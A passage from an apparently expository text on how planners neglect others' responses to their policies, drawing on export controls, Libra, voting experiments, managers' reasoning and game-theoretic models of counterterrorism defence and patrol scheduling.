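Supporters can also argue that China would have done some of what critics blame on the controls even without them. In 2015, seven years before the controls, its government set ambitious targets for making its own chips. It had also reportedly used rare earths as a weapon before, withholding them from Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010.

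Critics reply that the controls have strengthened both tendencies. A Chinese company that can't rely on American chips has more reason to buy Chinese ones, even if they're worse, and its purchases help fund the development of better ones. China's retaliation has also hurt American manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI. A planner who measured only China's computing power would miss this harm. But a fair assessment has to attribute each harm to the policy that provoked it. China imposed the rare-earth controls of April 2025 in response to tariffs, and only their later expansion clearly followed a move on export controls.

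On this evidence, the controls have probably made it harder for Chinese AI companies to get computing power, so the controls' offset ratio on that outcome is likely below 1. Whether that is worth the shortages depends on how much a lead in AI matters to American security, which trade data can't show.

### When regulators respond

Governments can also be the ones responding to a plan. In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that it planned to launch the next year with 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. A reserve of ordinary currencies and government debt would back each coin. Similar coins had attracted little official attention, but Facebook had more than two billion users, and finance ministries and central banks feared that Libra could weaken their control over money.

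Within weeks of Facebook announcing Libra, members of the US Congress asked it to stop work on the project, and in September France's finance minister said he would not allow Libra in Europe. In October two US senators wrote to three of the project's partners, Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that regulators might examine all of their payment activities if they stayed. All three left within days. The threat worked because it put at risk the partners' existing businesses, which were worth far more to them than a share in Libra.

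Facebook expected some regulation, so it published its plans a year ahead and promised not to launch without American approval. It then made concessions. In 2020 the project dropped its plan for a single coin backed by many currencies and changed its name to Diem, and in 2021 it moved from Switzerland to the United States. But in January 2022 Diem sold its assets, saying that talks with federal regulators had made clear it could not go ahead. No coins ever entered circulation, so by that measure the offset ratio was 1.

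Some of the official response to Libra has outlasted the project. In 2020 the European Commission proposed stricter rules for widely used digital coins, and these rules now apply to other companies. China's digital currency is less clearly a response to Libra. Its central bank sped up work on the currency after the Libra announcement, but had started the research in 2014.

Regulators may also become more lenient as companies put pressure on them. *The Dynamics of a Policy Outcome* (Foarta, Callander and Sugaya, 2022) models a legislature that opens a monopoly to competition. New firms pay a fixed cost to enter. The former monopolist can then try to buy its rivals one at a time, but it has to spend money on lobbying to get the regulator to approve each takeover.

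Suppose the monopolist used to earn 36 a year. In the model's market, two competing firms would earn 16 each and three would earn 9 each. A rival will sell only if it is paid what it would have earned by staying. With three firms in the market, buying the first rival costs the equivalent of 9 a year and raises the buyer's profit from 9 to 16, so the buyer loses 2 on this purchase. But buying the last rival costs 16 and raises profit from 16 to 36, a net gain of 4. The two purchases together gain 2 a year, so a patient firm will make both if lobbying is cheap enough.

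With four firms in the market, buying all three rivals would cost the former monopolist 30.76 a year and raise its profit by only 30.24, so it doesn't buy them. Foarta and colleagues prove that there is always a threshold number of firms above which competition lasts. At or below that number, the market returns to monopoly, even though the law hasn't changed.

A policy that is going to fail can attract more new firms than one that will last. Suppose entering the market costs the equivalent of 10 a year. If the regulator blocked all takeovers, one newcomer would enter and earn 16, but a second would stay out because three firms would earn only 9 each. If takeovers are possible, two newcomers enter because one will sell out for 9 and the other for 16, an average of 12.5. The market therefore starts with three firms instead of two and looks more competitive, but the takeovers soon make it a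 monopoly again.

Planners who judge by early results can therefore choose the policy that fails, because its early results are better. In earlier examples, such as British card fraud, early results only overstated a lasting benefit. A politician who faces an election soon may also prefer the failing policy, since voters will see the new competitors before they see the takeovers. Foarta and colleagues find that, in most cases, society ends up worse off than if the monopoly had continued, because the new firms' entry costs are wasted. The offset ratio is then above 1.

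Two American reforms from around 1980 illustrate the model. The break-up of the telephone company AT&T brought in many competitors, but the industry later merged back into a few large firms. The deregulation of trucking led to lasting competition. This comparison doesn't test the model, because mobile phones and the internet also transformed telecommunications in those years.

The model suggests that a legislature could ban takeovers outright or make regulators harder to influence. In the example, if lobbying cost the equivalent of more than 2 a year in total, the former monopolist would no longer buy out two rivals. If it cost more than 4 for a single takeover, even a two-firm market would stay competitive.

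## Why planners leave the response out

People can overlook a response even when they have everything they need to predict it. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2016) tested this with 768 students at Berkeley and Brown, two selective American universities. In most sessions, students first played five rounds of a *prisoners' dilemma*, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Most then voted on whether to play the next five rounds with a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting.

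| | Original game | Taxed game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 each | 8 each |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 3 for the cooperator, 11 for the defector | 2 for the cooperator, 7 for the defector |
| Both defect | 5 each | 1 each |

The tax lowers every payoff in the table, but it also makes cooperating the better choice. In equilibrium, players of the original game both defect and get 5, while players of the taxed game both cooperate and get 8. The gain of 3 breaks down as follows:

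direct effect, with both still defecting: 1 − 5 = −4

the player's own switch to cooperating: 2 − 1 = +1

the partner's switch to cooperating: 8 − 2 = +6

The offset ratio is 1 − (3/−4), or 1.75. A ratio above 1 is good here because the responses turn a loss into a gain.

Actual play came close to this. In a comparison group that played whichever game a computer picked, students cooperated 92% of the time in the taxed game and 16% of the time in the original. Yet 53.6% of the 528 students who voted chose the original game.

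Some students started with the taxed game instead and voted on whether to leave it. Their instructions described the change as a subsidy and never mentioned a tax. Half of them voted for the worse game, so neither attachment to a familiar game nor dislike of the word "tax" can explain the result.

### Half the true response

After the vote, the students predicted how often other people would cooperate in each game, and could earn money for accuracy. On average, those who had started with the original game expected cooperation to be 35 percentage points higher under the tax, but it was actually 76 points higher.

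This error is large enough to reverse the decision. For a student who plans to defect in the original game and cooperate in the taxed one, the expected gain from the tax is −3 + 6*d*, where *d* is the expected rise in the partner's chance of cooperating. The tax is worth having only if *d* is above 0.5. At the predicted rise of 0.35, the student would expect to lose 0.9 points a round, but at the true rise of 0.76, the expected gain is about 1.6 points.

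The students might have voted for some other reason and then made predictions to match. To rule this out, Dal Bó and colleagues ran a second experiment with 192 students, whose partners were computers that copied the choices of earlier players. Half the students saw genuine records of groups that had cooperated equally often in both games, and the other half saw genuine records of groups that had cooperated far more under the tax. The students' own moves were fixed in advance, so the records could affect their votes only by changing what they expected of their partners. Among students who saw equal cooperation, 76% supported the worse game, compared with 42% of those who saw more cooperation under the tax.

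Experience also helped. In sessions where participants voted before each of the last five rounds, the share choosing the original game fell from 50.8% to 28.3%. But about three quarters of those who still chose it at the end had already played the taxed game, and most of them had seen enough extra cooperation to justify switching.

Some people may reason correctly themselves but doubt that others will. Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini (2025), in *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy*, ran a similar experiment with a representative sample of British adults and varied what participants learned about other people's scores on reasoning tests. Support for the better game came mainly from people who scored well and were confident in others' abilities. A capable voter may reject a good reform because they expect other people to misunderstand it and carry on as before.

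Elected planners may leave the response out because voters overlook it. A minister who expects a congestion charge to clear the roads still has to win over voters who are thinking only about the charge.

### Policies that appeal to pessimists

*A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) repeated the vote in Valencia with the same payoffs, and only 27.5% of participants supported the tax. It then redesigned the policy instead of correcting people's beliefs. Its "priority" policies give a prize to any player who cooperates while their partner defects, and penalize the partner by the same amount. The payoffs below are for one player.

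| | Both cooperate | Player cooperates alone | Player defects alone | Both defect | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 9 | 3 | 11 | 5 | – |
| Tax | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 27.5% |
| Tax with prize and penalty | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 41.7% |
| Prize and penalty only | 9 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 70% |

A pessimist who plans to cooperate but expects the partner to defect would get only 2 under the tax, less than the 5 each player gets from mutual defection in the original game. With the prize, this pessimist expects 7 or 11 and votes for the reform. Once the reform is in place, nearly everyone cooperates, so there is rarely a lone cooperator to reward. Some countries use a similar incentive for organ donation by moving registered donors up the waiting list if they need an organ.

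The redesign seems to have won over pessimists even though they remained pessimistic. About three quarters of participants in the most popular version still underestimated how much others would cooperate. Under the plain tax, support for the original game was about 9 points lower for each extra 10 points of cooperation participants expected, compared with about 1 point under the most popular version, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

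That version has no tax and a larger prize than the middle one, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Without the tax, mutual defection pays 5, as it did before, so there is no direct loss. The lack of a direct loss probably doesn't explain the result on its own. When Ghidoni and colleagues kept the middle version but raised its payoff for mutual defection to 5, opposition fell only from 58.3% to 50.8%, which was not statistically significant.

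*Equilibrium Neglect and Political Feasibility* reports similar evidence from a survey on congestion charging in six American metropolitan areas. Respondents underestimated how much a charge would reduce traffic, and those who expected little reduction tended to oppose it strongly. Support rose among both respondents and state legislators when the proposal included compensation that would be paid only if traffic stayed heavy. Civil servants preferred more conventional tools, even though they recognised that the compensation would be popular.

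Voters can also oppose a real carbon tax because they overlook the money it returns to them. Vora, in *Policy Blind Spots*, studied a carbon fee whose revenue is shared equally among everyone. Suppose the fee is $50 a tonne and the average person emits 10 tonnes. Someone who emits 6 tonnes pays $300 and gets $500 back. Vora found that 48% of Americans supported this policy, while 83% supported an equivalent one that would pay this person $200 for emitting 4 tonnes less than average. Many of the voters had overlooked the $500, a mistake people can make even if they correctly predict how everyone's driving and heating would change. A failed referendum on a carbon tax is therefore weak evidence that voters ignored how people would respond. The students at Berkeley and Brown can't have made this mistake, because they got none of their tax back.

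### What managers mention

Montgomery, Moore and Urbany (2003), in *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*, studied people who make competitive decisions for a living, rather than students voting on an unfamiliar game. In the first study, business students interviewed 101 managers who had recently changed a price or launched a product, asking what they had considered at the time and what they would ask themselves if facing a similar decision today. In the second, 47 executives playing a business simulation listed what they would consider before entering a market, raising their advertising budget or cutting a price. Coders then sorted the answers from both studies.

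| Factor | Managers who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Internal matters, such as costs and capacity | 89% |
| Customers | 82% |
| The market as a whole | 65% |
| Competitors' past or current behaviour | 56% |
| Competitors' expected future behaviour | 16% |
| Competitors' expected reactions to the decision | 6% |

The last figure, 6%, may understate how many managers think about reactions. People leave out things that seem obvious, and they forget parts of decisions they made months ago. A manager who said "they always match our prices" was describing past behaviour, but may well have been using it to predict a reaction. Someone who had thought hard about a rival might also have been reluctant to tell a student.

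The comparison between factors is more informative, because most of these problems affect every row of the table. The executives in the simulation gave fuller answers than the managers in the interviews and mentioned most other factors more often. Yet they mentioned competitors' reactions in only 17% of answers about price cuts, 4% of answers about entering a market and none about advertising. Competitors' choices strongly affect results in this simulation, so the executives had good reason to consider them.

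Only 5% of managers interviewed about a price change said they had considered reactions at the time, but 18% said they would ask about them if they were making a similar decision now. Several regretted not having considered them. The managers may have learned from experience, or the second question may have prompted them to think of more factors.

In the third study, 96 experienced managers and specialists saw these results and explained them. On average they found the pattern plausible. Their most common explanation, given by 90%, was that internal factors matter more, but this partly repeats the ranking they had just seen. Next, 81% cited the firm's culture, which covered the pressure for short-term returns, the appeal of things managers can control and the need to justify decisions to colleagues. A smaller share, 58%, said that uncertainty about competitors was impossible to resolve.

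### Short reasoning, fixed expectations and office incentives

One explanation for these findings is that people think only a few steps ahead. In *level-k* models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the usual illustration, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

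Levels 1 and 2 are the most common in laboratory games. When Dal Bó and colleagues had their students play the number game, the average choice was about 37, so the winning number was about 24. A player who reasoned to 0 would have done worse than one who stopped at 22. Good forecasters therefore need to judge how far other people will reason, as well as be able to reason far themselves.

A level-1 student voting on the tax expects others to cooperate half the time in both games. Defecting in the original game would then earn an average of 8, and cooperating in the taxed game would earn 5, so the student votes against the tax. A level-2 student expects others to defect in the original game and cooperate in the taxed one, so votes for the tax.

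The level-1 account fits the students' votes but not their predictions. Students who voted for the original game expected cooperation to be about 20 points higher under the tax, whereas level-1 players would expect no difference. The numbers students picked in the guessing game didn't predict their votes either.

Another explanation is that people make the static assumption, but in its pure form this also wrongly implies that the students would predict no change. Ghidoni and colleagues suggest a milder form, in which people expect a mix of past behaviour and the best response:

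expected behaviour = w × past behaviour + (1 − w) × best response

A *w* of 1 gives the static assumption, and a *w* of 0 gives perfect foresight. In the voting experiments, the best response changes from never cooperating to always cooperating, so the formula predicts an expected change of 1 − *w*. The American students expected a change of 35 points, which implies an average *w* of about 0.65. A planner with the same *w* would foresee roughly a third of a full response. The formula explains why people foresee only part of a response, but Ghidoni and colleagues devised it after seeing their results, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

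Some managers foresee a reaction but leave it out of their proposals, which neither explanation covers. A manager who asks for money to cut prices can support an estimate of production costs with invoices. Colleagues can more easily challenge an estimate of what a competitor will do, and a manager who wants the proposal approved has little reason to include bad news that nobody can verify. Managers who change jobs every few years may also have moved on before competitors react. Training in game theory would do little to change these incentives.

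### The case for sensible neglect

Predicting reactions may not be worth the trouble. The specialists and managers in the third study mostly blamed low returns, and far fewer mentioned the difficulty of getting or analysing information. This surprised many researchers. Montgomery and colleagues asked about 100 people at seminars, and 46% had expected managers to blame high costs, while only 39% had expected low returns. They also cite marketing studies which found that companies most often don't react to a competitor's move.

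Suppose a price cut earns a firm $100,000 if its rival doesn't match it and loses $60,000 if the rival does. If the rival matches 10% of cuts, cutting the price earns $84,000 on average. A perfect forecast would let the firm avoid the cuts that the rival would match, raising the average to $90,000. The forecast is therefore worth $6,000, and a firm that would have to pay more than that is better off without it. If the rival matches half of all cuts, a perfect forecast is worth $30,000. Real forecasts are worth less because they are sometimes wrong.

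This argument justifies not predicting a particular reaction, but it doesn't justify assuming there won't be one. If the rival matches 70% of cuts, cutting the price loses $12,000 on average. The firm can avoid that loss without studying the rival's plans if it knows how often the rival has matched past cuts. The managers who said the uncertainty couldn't be resolved had a reason to use a rough average or a range, but leaving the reaction out amounts to estimating it at zero.

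The lack of visible reactions in some markets is also ambiguous, because rivals may be unharmed by a move or may not have noticed it. In a simulation study by Clark and Montgomery, managers failed to notice 79% of their competitors' reactions. If rivals are just as inattentive, a firm can safely ignore them only until one of them starts paying attention. Only 2% of respondents in the third study said firms paid little attention to reactions because competitors had little effect on one another.

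### Telling the two apart

If planners sensibly allow for the usual response because they can't predict each case, their forecasts should be too optimistic about as often as too pessimistic. If they are neglecting responses by mistake, results should repeatedly fall short of forecasts wherever responses tend to offset the benefit. A firm or ministry could check this by recording the predicted effect of each decision and comparing it with the outcome. One shortfall is weak evidence, but an average shortfall of a third across 50 decisions would be hard to explain by chance.

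The American students fail this test, since on average they underestimated the change by more than half. They had full information and unlimited time, so the burden of research doesn't explain their error. But careful thought takes effort, and the stakes were small. Choosing the better game was worth almost $3 over five rounds, and in some sessions each student had only a one-in-six chance of deciding the game for the group, so careful voting was worth about 50 cents. An experiment with much larger stakes would show whether the error persists.

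If planners have sensible reasons for neglecting reactions, they should also pay more attention to them where they are frequent or costly. Managers do mention reactions more for prices than for advertising or new products, and respondents in the third study noted that reactions to a price change come faster and are easier to see. This counts in favour of the neglect being sensible. However, even for prices in a simulation where competitors clearly mattered, more than four in five executives didn't mention reactions.

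The most direct evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned some management teams to write down the likely reactions before each decision. If those teams earned no more than the others after paying for the extra time, neglecting reactions would look sensible. Clark and Montgomery found that missing competitors' reactions hurt performance, while seeing reactions that weren't there neither helped nor hurt. But managers who notice more may also be better at their jobs in other ways, an explanation that random assignment would rule out.

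The same trial could test whether office incentives lead managers to leave out reactions they expect, by paying them for accurate private forecasts and comparing these with their official proposals. If managers predicted reactions well in private but left them out of their proposals, the omission would point to office incentives rather than a reasoning error, although their firms would still be acting as if nobody would react.

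## Planning when the opponent's aims are uncertain

The defence games described earlier assume that the defender knows how much the attacker values each target. Governments seldom know this about terrorists, and around 2010 American risk analysts disagreed sharply about how to plan without this knowledge.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Many analysts estimate terrorism risk with a formula from probabilistic risk analysis, a method that grew out of studies of nuclear reactor accidents:

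risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. If terrorists have a 2% chance of attacking a port this year, half of such attacks succeed and a successful one kills 1,000 people, the risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 10 expected deaths.

Two identical ports have a total risk of 20 deaths. If new detectors halve the vulnerability of one port, the formula gives a new total of 15. But terrorists who notice the detectors may plan to attack only the other port. If they do, the threat there rises to 4% and the risk to 20 deaths, so the detectors have not reduced the total risk.

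In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security used a more elaborate version of this method to compare 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. Experts supplied a probability for each step of an attack, including the terrorists' decisions. Two years later a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, told the department to correct the assessment before basing decisions on it. The committee found mathematical errors, but it also objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events, like storms. It argued that the probability that an adversary will choose a particular action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

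Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilistic risk analysis for terrorism in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the risk is terrorism or a natural hazard. Intelligence agencies watch terrorists constantly, and the information they gather is incomplete but among the best available. Analysts can turn it into probabilities and combine it with other models of terrorist behaviour.

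Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the attacker's knowledge matters more than the analyst's. They imagined experts ranking five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The attacker therefore chooses the third, which makes the experts' ranking wrong.

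Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. Brown and Cox gave made-up records of successful attacks of two types, by two groups that the defender can't tell apart:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups, and it looks harder in the totals only because ordinary attackers have made nearly all the attempts at it. A defender who sees only the totals will conclude that type A is the bigger danger and defend against it. If the new defences push attackers from A to B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

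Brown and Cox disagree with Ezell less than their bad-tempered exchange suggests. Ezell complained that they had merely "repackaged" limitations he had already identified, and they replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had refuted none of their examples. But Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, and Ezell's principle doesn't require analysts to keep the threat fixed. In the two-port example, an analyst could estimate the threats as 2% and 2% without the detectors, and 0% and 4% with them. The formula would then give the right answer. It misleads planners when they estimate the threat once and use the same figure to compare different defences.

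The practical question is how to estimate a separate threat for each defence when nobody knows exactly what the attacker wants.

### Learning from past responses

A planner can begin by listing what the opponent could do. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) describes the ways attackers can respond to a new defence. They can switch to another target or tactic, hide from the defence, or avoid it without changing the target or location. They can also attack the defence itself, put up with its effects, or reorganise to compensate.

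If planners put a scanner at a stadium gate, for example, attackers might choose a different stadium, conceal the weapon better, or throw it over the fence. They might also bomb the queue at the scanner, send more people and accept that guards will catch some of them, or recruit a member of staff. Some of these responses are neither substitution nor evasion. Even when attackers put up with a defence, it may weaken them, because the people and money they lose at the gate are not available for other attacks.

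The next step is to estimate which of these responses the opponent prefers. Jackson and colleagues inferred what they called "expressed adaptation preferences" from public records of how al-Qaeda and associated groups had responded to earlier defences. They also coded posts from jihadist internet forums and a small selection of seized documents for signs of what attackers wanted or what drove their decisions.

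Both kinds of evidence can mislead. Past choices depend on the options available at the time, so they raise the problem Lucas identified in economic policy. A group that has never bribed a guard may dislike bribery, or may never have needed it. The forum posts were a convenience sample, and people who post online may not be the ones who plan attacks. Past conduct is therefore most useful for setting rough initial probabilities and for checking that the planner hasn't missed a response the opponent has already used.

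### Putting probabilities on the opponent's aims

A planner who doesn't know what an attacker wants may still be able to judge which aims are more likely. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a model based on this idea, which Bier built with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. As in the earlier defence games, the attacker sees the protection before striking. But the defender has only a probability distribution over how much the attacker values each target, and divides protection among the targets to minimise expected loss.

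In the earlier game with two targets, A has a share *a* of the protection, and attacks on A and B succeed with probabilities 1 − *a* and *a*. Let *w* be A's share of the total value that the attacker places on the two targets. For an attacker who values A at 3 and B at 1, *w* is 0.75. The attacker strikes A if:

w × (1 − a) > (1 − w) × a

This simplifies to *w* > *a*, so a defender who knows that *w* is 0.75 should give A a share of 0.75, as before.

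If the defender knows only that *w* lies somewhere between 0.55 and 0.95, with every value equally likely, then the probability of an attack on A is:

P(A) = (0.95 − a) ÷ 0.4

The defender's expected loss, with *L*(A) and *L*(B) as the losses from successful attacks on A and B, is:

P(A) × L(A) × (1 − a) + (1 − P(A)) × L(B) × a

If both losses are 1, a defender who keeps A's share at 0.75 faces a 50% chance of an attack on each target and an expected loss of 0.5. Cutting A's share to 0.625 raises the chance of an attack on A to 81% but lowers the expected loss to 0.42. The attack probability is now an output, as the National Research Council's committee wanted, and it changes with the defence.

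| Defender's losses from A and B | Best share for A if *w* is known to be 0.75 | Best share for A if *w* is between 0.55 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The advice in *Strategic Adjustment* that defenders ignore their own priorities no longer holds when the opponent's aims are uncertain. A defender that can't be sure which target will be attacked should give more protection to the one it values most. Bier's model leads to the same conclusion.

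Bier also concludes that a target can be too secure. Suppose the attacker values two targets equally, but the defender would lose 10 from a successful attack on one and 1 from a successful attack on the other. Attacks on the important target succeed 30% of the time, and the defender can't lower that rate. If attacks on the minor target succeed only 10% of the time, the attacker strikes the important one, and the expected loss is 3. If the defender lets the minor target's success rate rise to 31%, the attacker strikes there instead, and the expected loss falls to 0.31. Bier suggests that occasional small attacks may even be a sign that a defence is working.

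The people who live near the minor target would presumably object, and a local government responsible only for them would refuse. This is partly why central control of the budget works better in the model. In the United States, however, Congress guaranteed each state 0.75% of state terrorism-preparedness grants regardless of its risk, and a fund intended for the seven or so cities in greatest danger grew to cover 80 within about a year.

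### Simulating the attacker's decision

Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks (2009) proposed a more flexible approach, which they called *adversarial risk analysis*. It supports one side, here the defender, and treats the other side's decision as something to forecast. The defender works through these steps:

1. Describe the attacker's decision as the attacker would see it, including the options, the possible results and how much each is worth.
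2. Put probabilities on everything about that decision that the defender doesn't know, including the attacker's beliefs as well as aims.
3. For one possible defence, draw a set of aims and beliefs at random and work out what that attacker would do. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Use the share of draws that lead to each attack as its probability, and calculate the expected loss.
5. Do the same for the other possible defences and choose the one with the lowest expected loss.

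In the example with equal losses, about 8,100 of 10,000 simulated attackers would strike A when its share of protection is 0.625. If there is a 50% chance that the attacker hasn't studied the defences and assumes that protection is split evenly, the best share for A rises from 0.625 to 0.725, and the expected loss falls to 0.37. An attacker who assumes an even split always strikes A, because *w* is above 0.5 throughout the range. The defender therefore gains from the chance that the attacker is badly informed, and a model with a perfectly informed attacker would not show this gain.

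This approach doesn't require the two sides to agree about probabilities, or even about what game they are playing. It becomes harder when both sides act at once, because the defender has to forecast what the attacker expects the defender to do, and so on without end. In practice the analyst stops after a step or two, as in level-k models of human reasoning.

Both approaches need a probability distribution over the opponent's aims, which intelligence officers may find hard to supply. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, ask officers the easier question of which cities terrorists would find most and least attractive. A computer then finds the weights on population, property losses and other features that would produce each officer's ranking. The model also includes an unknown feature, in case terrorists care about something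 the analysts have left out.

Wang and Bier tried this on ten American urban areas with two invented experts. For one expert, a model with only population and expected property losses put 40% of the weight on the unknown feature. When they added air departures and bridge traffic, that weight fell to 18%. A large weight on the unknown feature is therefore a sign that the planners' model doesn't capture what the expert has in mind, but it doesn't show whether the expert is right about terrorists.

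### Plans that work against several responses

When a planner has no good basis for assigning probabilities to the opponent's aims, they can instead look for a plan that gives an acceptable result whatever the opponent does.

In the example with two targets, a defender can divide protection so that an attack on either causes the same expected loss. If losing A is as bad as losing B, this means an even split, with an expected loss of 0.5 whatever the attacker wants. The plan based on probabilities gives A a share of 0.625. Its expected loss is only 0.42 if its assumptions are right, but 0.625 if the attacker turns out to care mainly about B. The even split has a slightly higher expected loss if those assumptions are right, but misjudging the attacker doesn't increase it.

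The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* applies the same logic to bioterrorism in three stages. The government invests in defences such as vaccines, the attacker sees them and chooses the attack that would still do the most damage, and the government then limits the damage with what it has already bought. The model assumes that the attacker wants exactly what the government fears most. If the attacker wants something else, the government should do no worse than the model predicts.

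Brown and Cox give an example in which the uncertainty is about what the attacker can find out. The attacker will strike one of two targets, say ports A and B, and wants only to succeed. An attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack kills a million people at an undefended port, 200,000 at a lightly defended one and 100,000 at a heavily defended one. The defender has enough resources to defend one port heavily or both lightly.

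An attacker who can't learn any more will choose B. But an attacker who can research B in advance will strike there only if the research shows that the attack would work, and will otherwise try A. If the attacker can research both ports, an attack takes place only if at least one would work, and the attacker picks A if both would. The expected deaths follow from these rules:

| Defence | No research | Research on B | Research on both |
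|---|---|---|---|
| A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A standard risk analysis would recommend concentrating on B, which is best against an attacker who can't do research. Defending both ports lightly is best in the other two cases, and its worst result is 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*, which means choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

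A planner who considers only the worst case may sacrifice a lot to avoid something very unlikely. *Robust decision-making*, developed largely at RAND, an American research organisation, is a less strict approach. Analysts test a plan against many combinations of assumptions, often thousands, to find the conditions under which it fails. They then look for changes that would make it fail less often, and show decision-makers the trade-offs involved.

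In the two-port example, this would show that concentrating on B fails when the attacker can do research. If research on B is the only concern, concentrating on B is still the better choice as long as the chance of no research is above 37.5%. The government can then ask its intelligence officers whether the chance is above that figure, which is easier than asking for an exact probability.

*Assumption-based planning*, which RAND developed for the US Army, starts from an existing plan. Planners list the assumptions the plan depends on and identify those that could fail during its lifetime. For each one, they consider *shaping actions*, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. They also choose *signposts*, events that would show that the assumption is failing and the plan needs revision.

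A government that concentrates on port B is assuming that the attacker can't research that port. As a shaping action, it could limit public information about port B, and as a hedge, it could store some equipment that it can move to port A. A report of strangers photographing port B's defences might be a signpost. When British card issuers made shops check smaller payments, they could similarly have treated a rise in purchases without a card present as a signpost.

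Signposts work less well against an opponent who knows about them. If a ministry announces that it will revise a rule when recorded evasion reaches 10%, companies have a reason to keep the recorded figure at 9%. A signpost is more reliable if the opponent can't easily hide or manipulate it, as with the accident counts in Rajasthan. Planners also need to decide in advance how they will respond to a signpost, because officials who have defended a plan for years can usually find a reason to wait.

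All these methods protect only against responses planners have thought of. A plan that performs well in 10,000 simulations can still fail against a tactic that none of them included. Brown and Cox therefore recommend spending more on resilience, so that a power grid, for example, keeps working or recovers quickly no matter what damaged it.

### Patrols in Los Angeles and Boston

Some security agencies have used such models to plan checkpoints and patrols. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) mentions two of the best-known systems. Los Angeles International Airport introduced ARMOR in 2007 to schedule random checkpoints on the roads into the airport. The US Coast Guard has used PROTECT to assign patrols in Boston, New York and Los Angeles.

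Both systems treat the problem as a leader–follower game. Officials estimate what a successful or failed attack on each target would be worth to each side. The software then calculates how often to guard each target and draws a random schedule with those frequencies. Important targets get more protection, but nobody can predict where the guards will be on a given day. ARMOR allows for several types of attacker with different aims and assigns each type a probability.

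PROTECT also allows for attackers who make mistakes. It uses a model called *quantal response*, in which an attacker is more likely to choose a better target but doesn't always do so:

probability of attacking A = e^(λU(A)) ÷ (e^(λU(A)) + e^(λU(B)))

*U*(A) and *U*(B) are the attacker's expected gains, and *λ* measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. If *λ* is 0, the attacker chooses at random. If *λ* is very large, the attacker almost always picks the better option. For example, if *U*(A) is 0.6, *U*(B) is 0.8 and *λ* is 5, the attacker chooses B 73% of the time.

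Researchers have evaluated these systems mainly through simulations, experiments in which volunteers play the attacker, and the opinions of security experts. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012), who built PROTECT, report that a Coast Guard team in Boston that took the attacker's point of view judged deterrence to be stronger after the system began. Patrol records also showed that the earlier schedule had followed a weekly pattern that an observer could have learned, and that the new one didn't.

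This is fairly good evidence that patrols became less predictable, but weak evidence that they deterred an attack, because the team was imagining how an attacker would react and may have expected the new system to be better. The absence of attacks adds almost no evidence of deterrence, because most ports would have no attacks in ten years either way. A port with a 2% chance of attack each year has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and new patrols that halve the risk raise that only to 90%. Even if patrols did deter an attack, the attacker might have struck somewhere else.

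The experiments in Rajasthan and Chile, which dealt with offences more frequent than terrorism, provide better evidence that unpredictability works. It is unclear whether their results apply to terrorists. Terrorists may study security measures more carefully than drunk drivers study police checks, so random schedules may hinder them more, but they may also be more likely to find another weakness.

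### When a better prediction leads to a worse plan

*Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a planner can predict as accurately as possible, choose the best plan for that prediction, and still fail.

The game in their proof could describe a ranger protecting elephants in a park with nine areas. One area is worth 3, six are worth 1 and two are worth nothing. The ranger predicts these values and divides patrol time accordingly. A poacher who knows the true values sees the patrol plan and picks an area. The ranger gains that area's value if a patrol is there and loses it if not.

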